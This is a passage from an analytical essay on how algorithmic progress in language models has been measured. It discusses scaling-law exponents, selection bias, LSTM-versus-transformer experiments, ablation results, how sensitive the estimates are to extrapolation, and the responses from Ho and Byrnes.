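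#### The explanation Ho and colleagues give

Ho and colleagues also noticed the difference and attributed it mainly to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. When they plotted loss against compute, their own curve, the Chinchilla law and an earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had similar slopes across most of this range. The curves separated below about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22, so it is hard to tell a large exponent from a small one by fitting data that lie between those limits.

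This explanation overlaps with the one about irreducible loss, because in the middle of the compute range a steep curve with a floor looks almost the same as a shallow curve without one. Kaplan and colleagues' law has a compute exponent of 0.048, while the replicated Chinchilla coefficients give αβ/(α+β) = 0.178 for reducible loss when compute is split optimally. At a total loss of 2.5, which takes about 1.5×10^20 FLOP by the replicated fit, only 27% of the loss is reducible, and the apparent exponent for total loss is 0.049.

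It does not account for the whole gap. Ho and colleagues say that their coefficients imply a compute exponent of roughly 1/20, close to that of Kaplan and colleagues, but with an optimal split the coefficients give about 0.025 in the preprint and 0.022 in the NeurIPS version. Their curve is therefore only about half as steep as the other two at this point. Selection, measurement errors and the relevance of the training text could explain some of the rest of the gap.

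They gave little weight to irreducible loss as a separate explanation because including it hardly changed the exponents, but in that fit, the estimated irreducible loss E was zero for WikiText-103.

### Ways to remove the bias

More published models would not help, because selection bias does not shrink as the sample grows. Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. For example, they could train models with an old and a new algorithm at the same sizes on the same text. Better laboratories could not then choose larger budgets, so the exponent would describe the effect of data alone. However, few researchers can afford such experiments at the scale of leading models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses controlled training runs but has to extrapolate to larger scales.

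He also suggests looking for an instrument, something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses without changing the quality of its algorithms. A lottery that gave some research groups extra computing time might work. Since winning wouldn't depend on a group's talent, comparing winners with losers would show the effect of compute.

Even a lottery could fail as an instrument if the winners spent their extra compute on research. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues used for time horizons, algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and a change in how fast that compute grows affects the rate of progress within months. An instrument would have to change only the final training run, or researchers would have to measure its effect before the algorithms improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the related possibility that developers created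 algorithms suited to large training runs because they were scaling up.

Fixing the exponent from experiments is cheaper. If β and E are known, we can move the data term to the left side of the one-input equation:

ln(L − E) + β·ln D = ln B − β_year·t − β·ε

Regressing the left side on the date gives an unbiased estimate of β_year because ε has no trend over time. Whitfill and colleagues did something similar when they estimated the effect of compute from families of models with the same algorithms.

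This works only if the borrowed values are right for the models in the data. Using 0.37 with E set to zero would bring back the result that algorithms got worse. The exponent also comes from transformers trained on one company's text, while many of the models in Ho and colleagues' dataset are recurrent networks trained on Wikipedia or old newspaper articles. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the equation, training set-up, evaluation and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions. It would be safer to retrain a sample of the older designs at several sizes, test them on the same benchmarks, and estimate both β and E from those runs.

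Statisticians have also developed ways to combine experimental and observational evidence. Chetty, Athey and Imbens (2025), in *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator*, use small experiments to remove selection bias from estimates based on large observational datasets. Research on language models fits this setting fairly well, since it has many published observational results and far fewer controlled runs.

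In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a recent paper, Gundlach holds data and model size fixed and estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year, a doubling roughly every 18 months. This is much slower than Ho and colleagues' pooled estimate of a doubling every 7.5 months, but still within their 90% interval. It is about four times as fast as the rate implied by the factor of nine, which is a doubling every six years.

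## When the benefit of an algorithm depends on scale

The augmented scaling law assumes that a year of algorithmic progress multiplies effective parameters and effective data by the same factors for models of every size. If an innovation helps large models more than small ones, measured efficiency can keep rising while developers only scale up an existing architecture. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, November 2025) suggest that the transformer was such an innovation. But the team trained only very small models, and most of the gain they report is an extrapolation.

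### A new architecture with a larger exponent

Suppose that two architectures have the same irreducible loss E, and that developers split compute optimally in both cases. The losses are

L_old = E + K·(C/C_0)^(−0.05) and L_new = E + K·(C/C_0)^(−0.06)

The two curves cross at C_0. To find how much compute the old architecture would need to match a new model trained with compute C, we set the losses equal:

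(C_old/C_0)^0.05 = (C/C_0)^0.06, so C_old = C_0·(C/C_0)^1.2

The gain, C_old/C, is therefore (C/C_0)^0.2. It is about 4-fold at 1,000 times C_0 and 16-fold at a million times C_0. Below C_0, the new architecture is worse than the old one.

If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues take from Epoch AI for leading models, the gain grows by a factor of 4.2^0.2, or about 1.3, each year and doubles every 29 months. This growth comes only from added compute, with no new algorithms since the switch, so a developer whose budget stays the same gets no further improvement.

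The formula also depends on which architecture's compute budget C refers to. If C is the old architecture's budget, the same two curves give a gain of (C/C_0)^(1/6), which is 10-fold instead of 16-fold when C is a million times C_0. The difference grows with the gap between the exponents.

### The transformer as a fixed percentage cut

Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer's benefit does not depend on scale when they estimated its contribution. Their model includes an extra factor for transformers that cuts the loss by 5.4% at every scale. They put the compute-equivalent gain at 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. A 9.6-fold gain is about two years of progress at the pooled doubling time of 7.5 months.

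A 5.4% cut is worth so much compute because the fitted exponents are so small. If loss falls as C^(−a), matching the cut takes (1/0.946)^(1/a) times as much compute:

| Compute exponent a | Compute needed to match a 5.4% cut |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.05 | 3.0-fold |
| 0.025 | 9.2-fold |
| 0.022 | 12-fold |
| 0.016 | 32-fold |

The preferred specification has an exponent of 0.022 when compute is split optimally. The published coefficients from the fit with the transformer factor imply an exponent of about 0.016, which puts the compute gain from the transformer near the top of the interval. So this gain depends at least as much on the estimated effect of scale as on how much better transformers predicted text.

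A fixed percentage cut is also equivalent to a fixed compute multiple only if the irreducible loss is zero, as Ho and colleagues assumed. With an irreducible loss of 1.8 and the compute exponent of 0.178 from the re-analysis of the Chinchilla experiments, the same 5.4% cut is worth more and more as the loss approaches its floor:

| Loss before the cut | Compute needed to match a 5.4% cut |
|---|---|
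| 4.0 | 1.8-fold |
| 3.0 | 2.3-fold |
| 2.5 | 3.3-fold |
| 2.0 | 78-fold |

With realistic scaling-law constants, even an innovation that cuts every model's loss by the same percentage helps large models far more than small ones. A single efficiency multiple for the transformer is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it applies.

### LSTMs and transformers trained side by side

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain at several scales by training both architectures themselves. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a compressed memory forward, while a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its window. They compared three designs:

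- an LSTM with one layer, based on the best practice from just before the transformer
- a "Retro" transformer, close to the original design of 2017
- a "Modern" transformer, with four later improvements

The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 million and 11.2 million. All trained on C4, a collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, which made the comparison fairer to the LSTM, the older design.

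They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the lowest losses at each level of compute. The exponent was about 0.093 for the Modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. So the improvements since 2017 hardly changed the exponent, while switching from LSTMs to transformers raised it by more than a third.

At a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the Modern transformer. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 26 times as much.

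The second figure already seems to be an extrapolation. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho puts the 26-fold gap at 3×10^16 FLOP, which fits the exponents only if it is the transformer's compute. An LSTM would need about 8×10^17 FLOP to match that transformer, but Ho notes that all the LSTM runs used less than 10^17. The fitted lines give a gap of about 14-fold for an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP.

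The LSTM exponent also comes from a narrow range of compute, less than tenfold, because the power laws use only points from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

Earlier studies cited in the paper disagree about whether architecture changes the exponent. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids when they varied the amount of translation data. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper exponent for transformers in speech models.

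Part of the difference could also come from how well each design was tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings at every size could improve the LSTM results. For example, training corrections reached back only 32 tokens in the LSTM, compared with the full 128-token window in the transformers. If larger LSTMs benefit more from long-range corrections, the shorter reach would make the LSTM's exponent look too small.

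### The other innovations

The same team measured the effect of individual improvements with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a system and leave the rest unchanged. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and counted the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| SGD to AdamW, a newer optimiser | 1.87-fold |
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
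| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| GeLU to SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17-fold |
| Layer normalisation to the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing an innovation tend to report larger gains from it than later papers that use it as a baseline. The introducing papers also tend to report larger gains than Gundlach and colleagues measured in their own experiments.

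They took estimates of other gains from the literature. By their reading, mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, improve training efficiency by at most about 2-fold. They put the gain from better datasets at about 3-fold and from better tokenisers at 1.6-fold. Multiplying these by the 6.28-fold gap between the LSTM and the Modern transformer gives about 60-fold at small scale, far short of the 22,000-fold estimate. In the abstract of the version listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, they specify that these small totals apply at low compute.

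#### Whether the gains multiply

The Retro transformer reverses four improvements at once. Multiplying their separate effects predicts a 3.43-fold gap between it and the Modern transformer, but the fitted lines give only a 1.33-fold gap. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a single old component works worse in a modern design than in the older design it came from.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the two numbers. The 3.43 comes from individual training runs, while the 1.33 comes from power laws fitted to points from 10^16 FLOP upwards and extrapolated to lower compute. Comparing individual training curves instead gives a 2.7-fold gap, which reduces the shortfall from 3.43 from more than half to about a fifth.

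Gundlach and colleagues scale down the combined effect of these improvements to match the smaller figure, 1.33. Using 2.7 instead would double the total gain they attribute to innovations that do not depend on scale.

### From small models to the frontier

To compare their results with those of Ho and colleagues, they extended the fitted lines to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute of a leading model in 2023. Their first version accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, and a revision cut this to 3,360-fold:

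| Change | November 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with compute split by the older Kaplan rule | 725 | 352 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 3,360 |

In the first version, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale together give a gain of about 2,700-fold. The paper describes this as 89% of the total gain, calculated on a logarithmic scale.

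The 2,700-fold gain is the extrapolated gap between an LSTM and a Retro transformer. The Chinchilla rule does not add to it, because both the LSTMs and the transformers in the experiments had plenty of data. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula to calculate how much worse the transformer would be under the Kaplan rule, and then divide the gain into two steps.

#### How much depends on the extrapolation

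The largest observed gap between the LSTM and the Modern transformer is about 14-fold. The first version extrapolates to a gap of about 3,600-fold at the 2023 frontier, which is more than 250 times as large.

The estimated gap at the frontier is also extremely sensitive to the LSTM exponent. If the 14-fold gap at the end of the LSTM data is exactly right and only the slope beyond it changes, an exponent 10% larger (0.074 instead of 0.067) reduces the gap at the frontier from about 3,600-fold to 600-fold. An exponent 10% smaller increases it to over 30,000-fold. An exponent estimated from less than a tenfold range of compute could easily be wrong by 10%.

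The size of the gap also depends on which architecture's compute budget is used. The paper's formal definition uses the older architecture's budget, and the same lines then give a gap of only about 370-fold at 1.3×10^22 FLOP. The figures in the first version match a calculation that gives the transformer that budget instead. This comparison is more useful because the leading models of 2023 were transformers, but it requires extending the LSTM line to about 5×10^25 FLOP.

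#### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

The gain from the Chinchilla rule depends on scale for a different reason. Under the Kaplan rule, the parameter count grows with training compute C as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27, whereas the Chinchilla rule increases both at similar rates. Models built by the Kaplan rule therefore have too little training data, and the shortfall grows with compute.

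Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the published Chinchilla equation gives the true loss, and calculated how much compute an optimal split would save. Their formula gives a saving of 2.6-fold at 10^16 FLOP, almost none at 10^19, 3.7-fold at the 2023 frontier and 7.3-fold at 10^23. The two rules agree at about the scale where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, which helps explain why the mistake was hard to notice. The NeurIPS paper by Ho and colleagues estimated a saving of only 1.25- to 1.6-fold. Any errors in the published Chinchilla constants, which fit the reconstructed experiments poorly, also affect the figures from Gundlach and colleagues.

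#### Comparing the total with 22,000

The first version describes its 6,930-fold total as within a factor of 3.2 of the 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues, but the two totals cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues count the 11 years from 2012, while Ho and colleagues count the nine years from 2014. Over 11 years, a doubling time of eight months gives about 93,000-fold, which is 13 times the first version's total and 28 times the revision's.

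Even the larger gap does not show that either estimate is wrong, because the pooled interval is wide enough to be compatible with both versions and with much smaller gains. At the slow end of the interval, a doubling time of 22.5 months, 11 years of progress would produce only about a 58-fold gain.

The figures for the transformer are also hard to compare. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its gain over the LSTM at 91-fold for the leading models of 2017. They say that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to it, but the NeurIPS estimate is 9.6-fold, and its interval ends below 60. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Sanderson and colleagues (2025), who estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at about 10^19 FLOP.

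### The choice of reference algorithm

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm we use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency improves by about 63% a year, because the gap between the architectures widens with scale. Compared with an ordinary modern transformer, the measured rate is zero, because every model in the series is twice as efficient as that baseline.

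Both rates are correct. The first measures how much more compute we would have needed without the transformer. The second is a better guide to what developers can expect from now on, since they already have the transformer. Forecasts for future models with a fixed compute budget would be far too optimistic if they used a rate measured against old methods.

Developers with less compute also gain less from better algorithms. At 10^18 FLOP, all the changes together make training only about 20 times more efficient than with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years. On these estimates, a university group with a small budget has gained less from algorithms than from better chips, while a leading company's gains from algorithms are equivalent to having thousands of times as much compute.

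#### Progress at a fixed target

Comparing transformers that reach the same loss avoids the problem, because the switch from LSTMs cannot affect the result. In the direct comparisons by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, a reduction of about 17-fold in four years. The Chinchilla rule and the innovations that do not depend on scale together reduce compute about 10-fold at the 2023 frontier, so they could explain much of that reduction. The comparison uses only a few models, but it suggests that transformers kept improving at a moderate rate even without further scaling.

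*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* covers a longer period. It says that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Scale-dependent gains over LSTMs cannot explain this reduction either. However, training time also falls when chips get faster, so the figure is hard to compare with counts of operations.

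### Responses from Ho and Byrnes

Anson Ho, first author on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, accepts the main criticism, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter that earlier estimates, including his own, mostly failed to account for gains that depend on scale. He finds the idea intuitively appealing because researchers have known for some time that some architectures scale better than others.

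But he does not accept the paper as a full explanation. He objects to relying on one study, and to extending its results by five orders of magnitude, since the dependence on scale might change with scale. The first version's total also implies a gain of only 2.23-fold a year, well below his best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. His guess includes training after the initial run on text, which the experiments do not cover. He also cautions that the paper's figures measure something somewhat different from the older estimates, which ignore dependence on scale.

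Ho thinks better data is the other main explanation. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would have grown a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, and he doubts that the changes in architecture are large enough to explain that. He draws on Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge points out that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell.

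Millidge also argues that developers have chosen data to suit the skills they care about. He expects that Llama 2 still answers questions about obscure forum posts and the history of internet spam better than the newer Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. On this view, part of the measured progress comes from training text that better matches the tests.

Distillation can save an especially large amount of training compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the training of BERT itself. But he notes that some studies find very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models. He is not convinced that either data or scale-dependent gains fully account for the measured rates. Capabilities improved during the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which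 he thinks is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent gains.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes goes further and argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. In his example, developers switch to transformers in 2018 and make no other algorithmic change, but the advantage over LSTMs grows 10-fold by 2025 because the models get larger. An analyst who compares the new models with LSTMs would still report about 1.4-fold algorithmic progress a year. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Chinchilla rule, are worth about 10-fold in total.

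He also thinks Gundlach and colleagues must have made some small errors, because their total comes close to the older estimate without including the methods that made long contexts practical, which he expects also account for some of the progress. The mismatch between the two periods may explain this, since it leaves more of the older estimate unexplained.

#### Would the regression make this mistake?

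A commenter on the post doubted that the regression by Ho and colleagues would show progress in Byrnes's example. Their dataset includes many models published at different times after 2018 and trained with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should in principle show no progress among them.

This is right if the exponent fits the transformers. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, a regression that uses 0.06 finds no progress after the switch, while one that uses 0.05 finds progress of about 1.3-fold a year because it attributes the unexplained benefit of scaling to the date. Over half the models in the dataset are not transformers, and most specifications give both kinds the same exponents, so the estimate probably falls in between. Separate exponents for transformers improved predictions in the NeurIPS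 version, which supports Byrnes's concern. The test of drifting exponents was too weak to count against it.

Another commenter listed more than 40 innovations from recent models and pointed out that the experiments had tested only a few. One of these innovations, the optimiser Muon, might alone improve efficiency about 2-fold. Gundlach replied that the innovations he considered most important on the list came after the period the paper covers, which ends in early 2023. So the paper's result is evidence about why the historical estimate was so high, but it provides little evidence about the rate of progress since then.

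### Did scaling lead researchers to these algorithms?

The appendix of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large models and asks why. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues start from the usual assumption that capability C depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = A·T

Under this equation, doubling A always doubles C, however little compute a developer has. They contrast it with an extreme alternative:

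C = min(A, T)·T

In this model, better algorithms help only while A is less than T. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100, and doubling A changes nothing. Doubling T raises capability to 400, because the extra compute also makes more of the existing algorithms useful. If compute stayed at T, no algorithmic discovery could raise capability above T².

They overstate the evidence when they say that Gundlach and colleagues show conclusively that the first equation is wrong, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. The finding that the gap between LSTMs and transformers grows with scale is still plausible.

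The paper's appendix argues against inferring that algorithms must always work this way. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing quickly. They had little reason to look for methods that would need far more compute than anyone could soon afford, and less reason to work on methods that help only at small scale. Economists call this directed technical change, and the paper lists it among the things its models leave out.

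The two explanations lead to different forecasts if growth in compute slows. If good algorithms inherently need scale, progress would slow too. If researchers have been responding to the growth in compute, they could turn to methods that work better within a fixed budget, and the historical record would understate what they could find. It is hard to tell from past data which explanation is right, because compute for leading models grew throughout the period. It might be more informative to compare the methods that leading companies chose with those developed by groups whose budgets stayed small.
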